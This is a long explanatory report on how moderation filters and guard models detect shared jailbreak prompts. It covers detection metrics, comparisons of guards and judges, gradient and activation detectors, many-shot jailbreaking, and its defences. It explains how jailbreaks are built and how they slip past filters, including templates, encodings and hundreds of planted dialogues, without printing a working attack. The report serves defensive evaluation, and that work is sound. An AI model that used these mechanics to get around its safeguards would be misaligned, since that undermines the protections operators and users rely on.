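# How moderation systems detect standardised jailbreak prompts

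## Jailbreak prompts and the systems that screen them

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a large language model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play, and shared successful ones on forums and dedicated websites. Researchers later built programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. A standardised jailbreak is one with fixed wording or a fixed structure that many people share and reuse.

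Companies that host models respond to jailbreaks with moderation systems, which are filters outside the model that screen prompts, answers or both, and block or flag what looks harmful. Sharing a jailbreak lets people use an attack they could not have written, but it also gives a copy to whoever trains the filters. A jailbreak that works widely might therefore be easier to catch, though not necessarily.

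### Refusals and filters

A model's own refusals and the moderation system around it are separate defences. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests, so its refusals come from the same network that writes its answers. A moderation filter is a second program. It may be a specialised guard, which is a model trained only to classify text as safe or unsafe, or a general-purpose judge, which is an ordinary large language model asked whether a text is harmful.

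Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*). A separate classifier is useful because the operator can retrain it much more often.

A harmless request, such as how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, passes through the prompt filter, the model answers it, and the answer filter checks the reply. A harmful request takes the same route and can be stopped at any of three points. The prompt filter may block it before the model starts writing. If the filter misses it, the model may still refuse. If the model complies, the answer filter may catch the reply, since even a disguised request can lead to a plainly harmful answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built an answer filter that scores the reply as the model generates it and can stop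 it partway through.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents the path from prompt to answer as Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), where P is the prompt and LLM is the model. The inner filter screens the prompt and the outer one screens the answer. In this setup, a jailbreak succeeds only if it gets past both filters and the answer serves the harmful goal.

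Real services often have more layers than this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, includes monitors that check a model's reasoning before it answers. Some operators also use probes, small classifiers that work on the model's internal activations instead of its text. But if a model is available for anyone to download, whoever runs it can switch the filters off.

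### Template and payload

Many shared jailbreaks combine a reusable template, which can hold any request, with a payload, which is the harmful request that someone inserts.

A harmless imitation of a jailbreak template might describe a bakery where an old baker answers every question an apprentice asks, then end with a gap for a question. Filling the gap with "How do I bake a lemon cake?" completes the prompt, and swapping in a question about rye bread leaves almost all of the wording unchanged. A real jailbreak template is built the same way, but its author meant the scene to override the model's refusals, and the payload is something the model should not answer.

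Piet and colleagues represent a malicious prompt as *e* ∥ *p*, where *e* is the exploit (their word for the template) and *p* is the payload joined to it. Many of their examples come from JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 into 2024. Its users uploaded templates with a marked placeholder and voted on which ones worked. Visitors replaced the placeholder with a request and left the rest of the template unchanged.

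The split matters for detection because a filter may flag a harmful payload whatever surrounds it, or a familiar template whatever it contains. If a curious user puts the lemon cake question into a known jailbreak template, a filter trained on templates would probably flag the prompt, but one trained on harmful requests probably would not. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on what the operator wants to catch.

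### Standardised, universal and transferable

A jailbreak is universal if it works for many different harmful requests, transferable if it works on models other than the one it was made for, and standardised if people share and reuse its wording. Popular jailbreaks often have all three properties, which makes the properties easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, studied nonsense strings that a search program finds and appends to a request. On models whose developers had taught refusals by simple fine-tuning, most of these strings were universal, meaning they also worked on requests not used in the search, including requests from other subject areas. But they often failed to transfer to other models. Strings found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco did not increase harmful answers from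 Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B, and strings made for one size of Llama 2 failed on the other. (The paper's title uses "universal" to mean working across models, which this report calls "transferable".) Meade and colleagues do not rule out strings that transfer well, and they reproduced an earlier finding that some carry over to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

A jailbreak can also be universal without being standardised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An expert took ten minutes to find the first using a weakness that was already public, while the later system took more than seven hours and required a newly invented jailbreak. The new jailbreak worked across many requests, but people were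 not yet sharing it.

Standardised wording may stop working on most current models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on FAR.AI's tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected public prompts copied word for word to do less well, because providers patch the exact versions that circulate, but thought the underlying mechanism would carry over. They assumed this when designing their tests and did not measure it. The assumption separates a fixed wording, which a filter can learn, from the idea behind it, which can appear in text no filter has processed before.

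Researchers also define "universal" differently. In papers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, a jailbreak is universal if it works on most target questions in one domain, such as chemical weapons, even if it works on nothing else. Sharma and colleagues require "the vast majority" of questions in the domain, while Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, require only "a majority". Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which offered invited outsiders money for a universal jailbreak, was stricter. One jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, and Piet and colleagues mean a template that works with any payload. Counts of universal jailbreaks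 from different groups therefore cannot be compared.

### Three published forms

Many-shot jailbreaks fill a long prompt with harmful examples. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes prompts made of invented dialogues in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, followed by the attacker's real question. The company tested up to 256 dialogues in a single prompt. A filter that processes the whole prompt can use its length, repetitive structure and harmful examples to detect it.

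Short disguised requests change how a request looks but keep its meaning recoverable for the model. Anthropic gives the example of erratic capitalisation, and encodings belong to the same class. The filter gets very little text, and the words it learned to associate with harm may not appear in their usual form. It can still use the odd formatting as a signal, since few people write that way by accident, and it can screen the model's answer if that is in ordinary language.

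Recognisable templates rely on a fixed set-up, often a persona or a fictional scene, and many are written in ordinary prose. A filter trained on past copies can detect them because many users send the same sentences with a different request inserted, so each new copy nearly matches earlier ones. An edited copy may still keep the overall structure.

Timm and colleagues catalogue 67 techniques and note that attackers usually combine several, so a single prompt can contain a persona, a few planted examples and an encoded request. A filter built for one of these forms may then catch the prompt by detecting that part alone.

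### Measuring detection and success

Four rates recur in this research, and each has its own denominator.

| Rate | Counted over | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Harmful or jailbreak prompts | Those the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | Harmless prompts | Those the detector flags |
| Attack success rate | Harmful requests sent with the jailbreak | Those the model answers |
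| Pass rate | Jailbreak attempts | Those flagged neither at the prompt nor at the answer |

Papers do not all define the detection rate in the same way. Xin and colleagues calculate it over every harmful sample, whether or not the model answered it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) counts only successful jailbreaks, which is a harder and arguably more relevant test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports one detection rate for the prompt stage and another for the whole system.

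False-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless prompts researchers choose. Xin and colleagues matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta, flagged all the harmless prompts. *GuardrailAgent* reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for the GuardrailAgent detector on a different set of harmless prompts.

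An attack success rate needs a baseline, because a model may answer some harmful requests without any jailbreak. Meade and colleagues report the rate after subtracting that share. Calculating the rate also requires a person, or more often another model, to classify answers as harmful or not.

Pass rate is the easiest of the four to misread, because an attempt can pass without drawing a harmful answer. If the prompt filter misses a jailbreak and the model refuses, the answer filter has nothing harmful to flag, so the attempt still counts as a pass. In one of Xin and colleagues' tests, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag 27% of attempts, and none drew a harmful answer.

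### Bare models and deployed services

Most papers on attacks report success rates against a model with no filter on its input or output. Those rates are a poor guide to a deployed service, where an attempt succeeds only if no filter flags it and the model gives a harmful answer.

Suppose a jailbreak gets harmful answers to 80 of 100 requests on a bare model, and the filters around the deployed version flag 90 of the 100 attempts. The attacker gets between zero and ten harmful answers. The 80% figure cannot narrow that range, because the number depends on which ten attempts got through.

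The jailbreak attempts that a detector misses may well be the dangerous ones. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) tested a detector that works on a model's internal signals and found that it flagged 42.5% of the attempts that failed but only 14.8% of those that succeeded. The size of that gap is uncertain, ranging from about 9 to 45 percentage points. Still, the result suggests that a detection rate can be a poor measure of protection, since this detector mostly removed attempts that would have failed anyway.

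Filters also differ in how much they help. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time by attacking the open model Vicuna-7B. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A specialised guard cut that to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no difference distinguishable from noise. In a second kind of attack, another model rewrote the prompts, and the success rate against the specialised guard rose to 19%.

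Adding layers helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two filters each miss a share of the same prompts, *p*₁ and *p*₂, then the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Two filters that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they would miss 5.5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates built from safeguards measured singly came out too low in every comparison precise enough to tell: attacks on the assembled system did better than the separate figures implied.

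Outsiders rarely know which layers of defence a service uses. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their own results on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 because they could not see what filters OpenAI had placed around the models or whether it had already patched the attack. The same uncertainty applies to tests of current services. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four of them and found 63 that were universal on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It is not possible to tell from these counts alone how much of the difference comes from better refusals and how much from better filters.

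## How a prompt is scored and where the alarm threshold is set

Most detectors give each prompt a score, which should be higher for riskier prompts, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from the text alone, while others need access to a model's inner workings.

### Detectors that use only the text

Developers usually build a specialised guard by training an ordinary language model further on labelled examples. Meta made the original Llama Guard by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 10,000 prompts and responses, so that it replies "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, a language model gives every candidate word a probability, and Llama Guard's score is the probability of "unsafe". OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate probability for each category of harm. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used the highest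 of these as the overall score when comparing detectors.

An operator can download an open guard and run it locally, or send text to a vendor's guard over the internet. Neither requires access to the model that will answer the prompt.

An operator can use a general-purpose model as a judge without extra training, and ordinary paid access to the model is enough. The operator puts the user's prompt inside a question to the model and reads the reply. Xie and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer only "safe" or "unsafe", and flagged a prompt if "unsafe" appeared in the reply. But a one-word verdict provides no score to set a threshold on, so the operator has to reword the question or ask for a grade to make the judge stricter.

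Xie and colleagues ran both kinds on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with toxicity labels. GPT-4 caught 83% of the harmful prompts, but only 48% of its alarms were right. Llama Guard caught 40%, and 74% of its alarms were right. These figures do not show which one separates harmful from harmless prompts better, because GPT-4 also raised alarms much more readily.

### Detectors that look inside a model

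Xie and colleagues' detector, GradSafe, measures how a model would have to change to comply with a prompt. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the model's loss, which is high when the model gives that reply a low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each model parameter. In certain parts of the network, harmful prompts produce similar gradients and harmless ones do not. Xie and colleagues suspect that pushing the model to comply with a harmful request works against its safety training, and so affects the same parameters each time.

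To find those parts they needed only four reference prompts, two harmful and two harmless (one of which asks how to make a cake). They cut the gradients into about 2.5 million rows and columns and averaged the two harmful prompts' gradients in each. Then they measured how closely each reference prompt's gradient pointed in the same direction as that average. This measure, cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1. They kept the slices where the harmful prompts' similarity exceeded the harmless prompts' by more than 1, about 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns. The score of a new prompt *x* is its average similarity over the kept slices *K*:

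*s*(*x*) = (1/|*K*|) Σₖ cos(*g*ₖ(*x*), *r*ₖ),

where *g*ₖ(*x*) is the new prompt's gradient in slice *k* and *r*ₖ is the stored average. A score above 0.25 raises an alarm.

At that threshold, GradSafe caught 67% of the harmful prompts in ToxicChat, and 75% of its alarms were right. Both figures were higher than Llama Guard's. GradSafe depends on the model having had safety training. On a second test set, XSTest, a summary measure of how well its scores rank prompts was 0.936 with the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.574 with the version that had no safety training. Random ordering would give about 0.44.

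Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so Xie and colleagues could not test the method on GPT-4. An operator whose chatbot runs on a closed model could still run a small open model beside it as a detector.

Other detectors use a model's internal representations, the arrays of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, stacked these arrays for many jailbreak and harmless prompts. They compressed each layer's stack with a tensor decomposition, a method that approximates a large block of data with a few recurring patterns. With 20 patterns per layer, each prompt becomes a list of 20 numbers, *z*. A simple classifier turns the list into a probability,

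*p* = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are weights learned from labelled prompts and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. This too needs a model whose internals the operator can read.

The classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well on all eight open models, even in early layers, but Kadali and Papalexakis give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. In another experiment, they skipped any layer whose probability exceeded 0.7 while the model was answering. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal answer. These figures measure the effect of skipping layers, not the classifier's detection rate, and a garbled reply to a jailbreak counted as a success.

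### From score to alarm

To get a false-positive rate of 1%, an operator can score 1,000 harmless prompts and set the threshold so that ten of them score above it. A lower threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also raise more false alarms.

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. To compare detectors fairly, researchers set each one's threshold to give the same false-positive rate and then count how many jailbreaks each one catches.

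Many papers report a different measure, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It takes in every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that look inside a model, using four open models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. These are their averages over the twelve families on Llama 2, with thresholds set on real user prompts:

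| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 5% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |

MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts. Its AUROC is almost the same as GradSafe's, but it catches far fewer jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate. None of these detectors caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average at that rate on any of the four models. Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of one jailbreak family at a 5.4% false-positive rate and all of it at 7.6%. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that accept images. GradSafe and HiddenDetect caught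 a moderate share of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and that share depended heavily on the model and the attack.

How well a threshold works depends on the harmless prompts used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to real user prompts. GradSafe's false-positive rate on those prompts was between 8% and 30%, depending on the model. Resetting the thresholds on real user prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on the model Mistral, GradSafe's average detection rate fell from 75% to 35%.

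PromptGuard flagged every harmless prompt in Xin and colleagues' test, but in *GuardrailAgent* a detector of the same name, possibly a different version, flagged only 0.6% of a revised set of harmless prompts. On the same revised set, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%, the GuardrailAgent detector 1.6% and OpenAI's moderation filter 2.2%.

Some detectors also depend on stored examples of attacks, and including copies of a standard jailbreak can greatly improve detection or make it worse. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.2% of one family of near-identical prompts that differ mainly in an added string of characters. Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of the 1,600 reference prompts with prompts built the same way as that family. Detection of the family rose to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family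 and of nearly everything else.

### How many alarms are right

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber jailbreaks. If a million prompts include 1,000 jailbreaks, a detector with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags 999 harmless prompts, and about 49% of its alarms are correct.

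In general, the share of alarms that are right is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption made for the example, and the answer depends heavily on it. If one prompt in a hundred were a jailbreak, a 1% false-positive rate would already make about 49% of alarms right.

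At a 1% false-positive rate, catching all 1,000 jailbreaks instead of 950 would still leave only about 9% of alarms correct. This is the main reason to judge detectors at low false-positive rates. An operator who blocked every flagged prompt at the 1% rate would turn away about ten harmless prompts for each jailbreak stopped. Sending flagged prompts to a second, more careful check would only briefly delay the users who sent harmless ones.

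Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large test set. If a detector flags none of 300 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%, which would mean about 13,000 false alarms in the example.

### BELLS-O: 33 systems compared

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 moderation systems from 17 developers, including specialised guards and general-purpose judges, on detection, false alarms, speed and cost. None of its three authors sells guards. The study asked each judge the same short question about whether a text was harmful, with the judge's reasoning switched off or set to the minimum to save time.

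The researchers assembled 1,400 prompts to test plain harmful requests: 100 in each of 11 categories of harm, such as cyberattacks and self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. In most harmful categories, they wrote 30 prompts by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and generated the other 30 with an uncensored Mistral model. Two researchers approved every prompt. A second set, for testing answer filters, has 1,300 prompts paired with answers. A model wrote all the answers, and one researcher checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs and all 300 harmless ones.

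In an early run, a small Mistral model called Ministral 3B detected 97% of harmful prompts, a suspiciously large lead over the other systems. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was picking up the style of a related model that had generated some of the prompts. After they had another model paraphrase the generated prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores did not change materially.

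They also built two jailbreak sets. One wraps 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in 13 techniques, giving 6,406 prompts. The other, BET, has 9,069 prompts that can combine several techniques, but it draws on only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. Two public collections, WildJailbreak and In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, complete the jailbreak test. Two more cover prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text to hijack an application.

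The table gives some of the results. "Plain" means harmful requests without a jailbreak, and the jailbreak rates are averages over the separate datasets. The times and costs in the jailbreak rows also include the prompt-injection tests.

| Test | System | Kind | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
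| Plain | gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Plain | Ministral 3B | Judge | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Jailbreak | Lakera Guard | Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Jailbreak | GPT-5.2 | Judge | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Jailbreak | gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | $0.14 |
| Jailbreak | GPT-5-mini | Judge | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | $0.11 |
| Jailbreak | PIGuard | Guard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 | $0.07 |

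On plain requests, the best guards and judges were about equally accurate. The differences in detection between Qwen3Guard and the two judges in the table were not statistically significant. Nor were the differences between the leading guards and judges on answers, where the top five systems had detection rates between 94% and 96%. But specialised guards varied widely in quality. Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of plain harmful prompts and ShieldGemma-2B only 18%, while the judge Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65%.

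Qwen3Guard's result also depends on where Waibl and colleagues put the threshold. The guard has a middle label, "controversial", which they counted as harmful. Counting it as harmless would have cut detection from 94.9% to 82.3%.

On jailbreaks the pattern reversed, and judges had the higher median detection rate on three of the four datasets. Their median false-positive rate was 14%, against 50% for guards. Waibl and colleagues did not fix a common false-positive rate, so Lakera Guard's first place in detection is little evidence that it can tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts, most of which it also flagged. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and PIGuard is clearer because GPT-5.2 caught more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms.

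A likely explanation is that the guards respond to the form of an attack and the judges to what the user is asking for. A plain harmful request resembles the examples in a guard's training data, so a small model can learn to recognise it. A jailbreak surrounds the request with unusual text, and a guard that has learned to associate such text with attacks will flag the prompt whatever the request is. BELLS-O labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper as harmless, so flagging the lemon cake question inside a known template would be a false alarm.

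The reversal also involves different guards. Waibl and colleagues ran each guard only on its main task, so the five they tested on jailbreaks were products built to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection. They did not run the jailbreak test on Qwen3Guard or most of the other guards that did well on plain requests. The results therefore show that judges beat these five products on most of the datasets, but not that judges beat guards in general.

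Guards outperformed judges on one of the four datasets, In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts, a collection of jailbreaks that people had actually used. The median guard detected 92% of them, and the median judge about 73%. This dataset is probably the closest of the four to standardised jailbreaks, and because it is public, some guards may have trained on the same prompts or near copies. BELLS-O has no false-positive rate for it because nobody had verified that the collection's ordinary prompts were harmless.

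Guards also did better than judges on prompt injection. PIGuard detected 92% of injections at a 0.3% false-positive rate, while the best judge detected 69%. The judges may have been at a disadvantage because they were asked about harm, and many injected instructions are not harmful in themselves.

A judge's own safeguards can interfere with its verdicts. The small open model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on a quarter of the jailbreak and prompt-injection prompts, mostly because it refused to reply. When Anthropic's classifiers blocked a prompt sent to a Claude judge, Waibl and colleagues counted the block as a verdict of "harmful". Excluding those blocks would lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on jailbreaks from 14.4% to 3.5%.

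These false-positive rates come from harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so the rates do not belong in the base-rate calculation above. The jailbreak figures also come from a single run, and the tests leave out borderline requests, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks optimised automatically against a particular model.

The median guard was about five times as fast as the median judge on plain content and 37 times as fast on jailbreaks, although the timings for guards running locally leave out network delays. Cost depended more on how the operator runs the system. Qwen3Guard cost about $130 per million plain prompts when it processed them one at a time, and about $4 when it processed them in large batches on a cheaper chip. Screening a million prompts at the jailbreak rates in the table would cost about $1,050 with GPT-5.2, $140 with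 gpt-oss-120b and $70 with PIGuard. An operator can reduce cost and delay by calling an expensive judge only for prompts that a cheaper filter has flagged, but the judge then can't catch what the filter missed.

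## Long prompts filled with harmful examples

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic described in April 2024, relies on including a large number of invented dialogues in the prompt. Models still refused when there were a handful of dialogues, but often complied when there were hundreds.

The jailbreak became practical when models began to accept much longer prompts. A model's context window is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million, the length of several novels.

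### Why more examples work better

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning. If a prompt lists English words beside their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply the French. A many-shot jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering every request, so that the model will do the same.

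Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. The attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, prompts with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time, while the next best technique tested reached 2%.

The effect of adding examples followed a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = *Cn*^(−α) + *K*.

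The left side is an average over many questions, and it falls as the model becomes more likely to give a particular harmful answer. *C*, α and *K* are constants fitted to the data, and α determines how quickly extra examples help the attacker. If *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and α sets its slope. If α were also 0.5, using four times as many examples would halve the left side.

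Performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the jailbreak uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. It may therefore be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, probably because they learn from examples faster.

Some later models resist the attack better. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompts with 256 examples succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. The success rate on both models still rose with the number of examples.

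### Changing the model or the prompt

A shorter context window would stop the attack, but users would lose the benefits of long prompts. Anthropic tried training models to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples, then tested them with up to 30. The training raised the number of examples an attacker needed but barely changed how quickly the attack became more effective as examples were added, so a long enough prompt would still succeed.

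Anthropic had more success with changes to the prompt, and in one test the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. According to the full paper, the researchers placed warnings before and after the user's prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. The prompts contained 205 examples and asked for help with deception. The company's announcement attributed such gains to methods involving "classification and modification" of the prompt, but this test used no classifier, so the 2% figure is not evidence about detection. The researchers left the effect of the warnings on harmless prompts for future work.

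A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training could change the slope. Chat models use special labels to mark who is speaking, the user or the assistant. An operator can strip these labels from a user's message, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks with real labels and with invented ones, each ending in a proper response. On three of four test sets, adding examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. They think their result differs from Anthropic's because their training data included invented labels.

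On one set of harmful questions, with 48 examples in the prompt, two AI judges rated about 55% of the original model's responses appropriate. Stripping the labels alone raised that share to 99%, and training alone raised it to 98%. Stripping was less effective against prompts designed to make the model insult the user, where training accounted for most of the improvement.

The experiment used one small model with a context window of 8,192 tokens. On the test set where adding examples still helped the attacker, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Training did not make the model refuse more harmless requests, but in long harmless conversations the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the trained model's.

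Chen and colleagues' defence, SafeEnd, needs no training. It adds one fixed example after the user's question, consisting of a harmful request and a refusal. These are the attack success rates on HarmBench:

| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

It is unclear how many examples the prompts behind the "no defence" figures contained. Chen and colleagues present the figures as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere they give 63.5% as the attack success rate on Llama with 64 examples and report only 22% on Qwen at the low end of a range from 32 to 256. With SafeEnd, attacks succeeded at most 4.2% of the time on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen across that range.

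Chen and colleagues designed SafeEnd around a theory of why the attack works. They tracked a model's internal representation of one harmful question as they added harmful examples before it. As the number of examples rose from one to 16, the representation moved gradually from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. Using a mathematical approximation, they argue that each example acts like a small step of harmful training and that a refusal acts like a step in the opposite direction.

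The effect of the refusal depended heavily on its position. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Anthropic had earlier found that refusals at the start had little effect, with 20 of them before a many-shot prompt lowering success only from 61% to 54%. This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the model gives more weight to the text just before its answer.

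SafeEnd had little effect on harmless use. Llama refused 9.2% of harmless requests on one test, up from 9.0%, and 8.4% on another, up from 8.0%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 examples. The success rates depend on classifications by one guard model, Llama Guard 3. Chen and colleagues call for tests against attackers who adapt to the defence.

SafeEnd adds the same example to every prompt, harmful or harmless, and produces no score or alarm. Because it does not detect jailbreaks, it has no detection rate, and an operator who relied on it alone would not learn who was attempting them.

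### What a detector can use

Many-shot prompts are conspicuously long. At the length Ackerman and Panickssery estimate, 256 examples take up about 32,000 tokens, far more than an ordinary chat message. But length alone is a poor reason to block a prompt, because people paste in contracts, code and whole books. A dangerous prompt may also be shorter, since Anthropic found that combining the method with other jailbreaks reduced the number of examples needed.

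The repeated dialogue is more distinctive. Anthropic noted that an operator could monitor for it, although a customer-service log has a similar structure. When the researchers changed the format of the dialogues, the attack still worked and may have become more effective. A filter that searches only for particular labels would miss these variants.

The best evidence is usually the harmful text itself, because the examples have to show an assistant answering harmful questions to give the model a pattern to continue. In Anthropic's tests, examples from a wide range of harmful subjects worked even when they didn't match the subject of the final question, so a filter needs to check for every kind of harm. This check will also flag some harmless prompts, such as one from a moderator who pastes in a day's abusive comments and asks for a summary.

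Perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model predicts poorly, are much less effective. They can catch the nonsense strings that some search programs produce, but many-shot dialogues are in ordinary prose. This is probably why a perplexity filter in Chen and colleagues' tests reduced the success rate of many-shot prompts on Llama only from 63.5% to 56.5%.

If enough examples shift a harmful question's internal representation towards that of a harmless one, a detector that examines only the final question's representation might also miss it. Chen and colleagues did not test any such detector.

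### Splitting text that is too long

Many specialised guards cannot process a long prompt in one piece. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens, and its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. DragonHPC's software, documented in *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, then gives the whole text the highest score of any segment, so one high-scoring segment anywhere in the prompt is enough to flag it.

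Taking the highest score makes false alarms more common. Suppose a harmless prompt of about 20,000 tokens fills 40 segments, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^40 ≈ 3.9%.

A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless segments would flag about one in 25 harmless prompts that are 40 segments long. At 1% per segment, it would flag about 33% of them. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate on its private test set, but an operator who used that threshold on long documents would flag many harmless ones. Keeping the false-positive rate for 40-segment prompts at 0.1% would require a rate of about one in 40,000 per segment, and confirming a rate that low would take a very large set of harmless text.

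Real segments are not independent, because they come from the same document. A crime novel or a computer-security manual may contain dozens of suspicious-looking passages, while a cookbook may contain none. Some systems also overlap neighbouring segments, as F5's *Prompt Guard* describes, so that an attack at the edge of one segment also falls inside the next. One sentence can then cause two false alarms.

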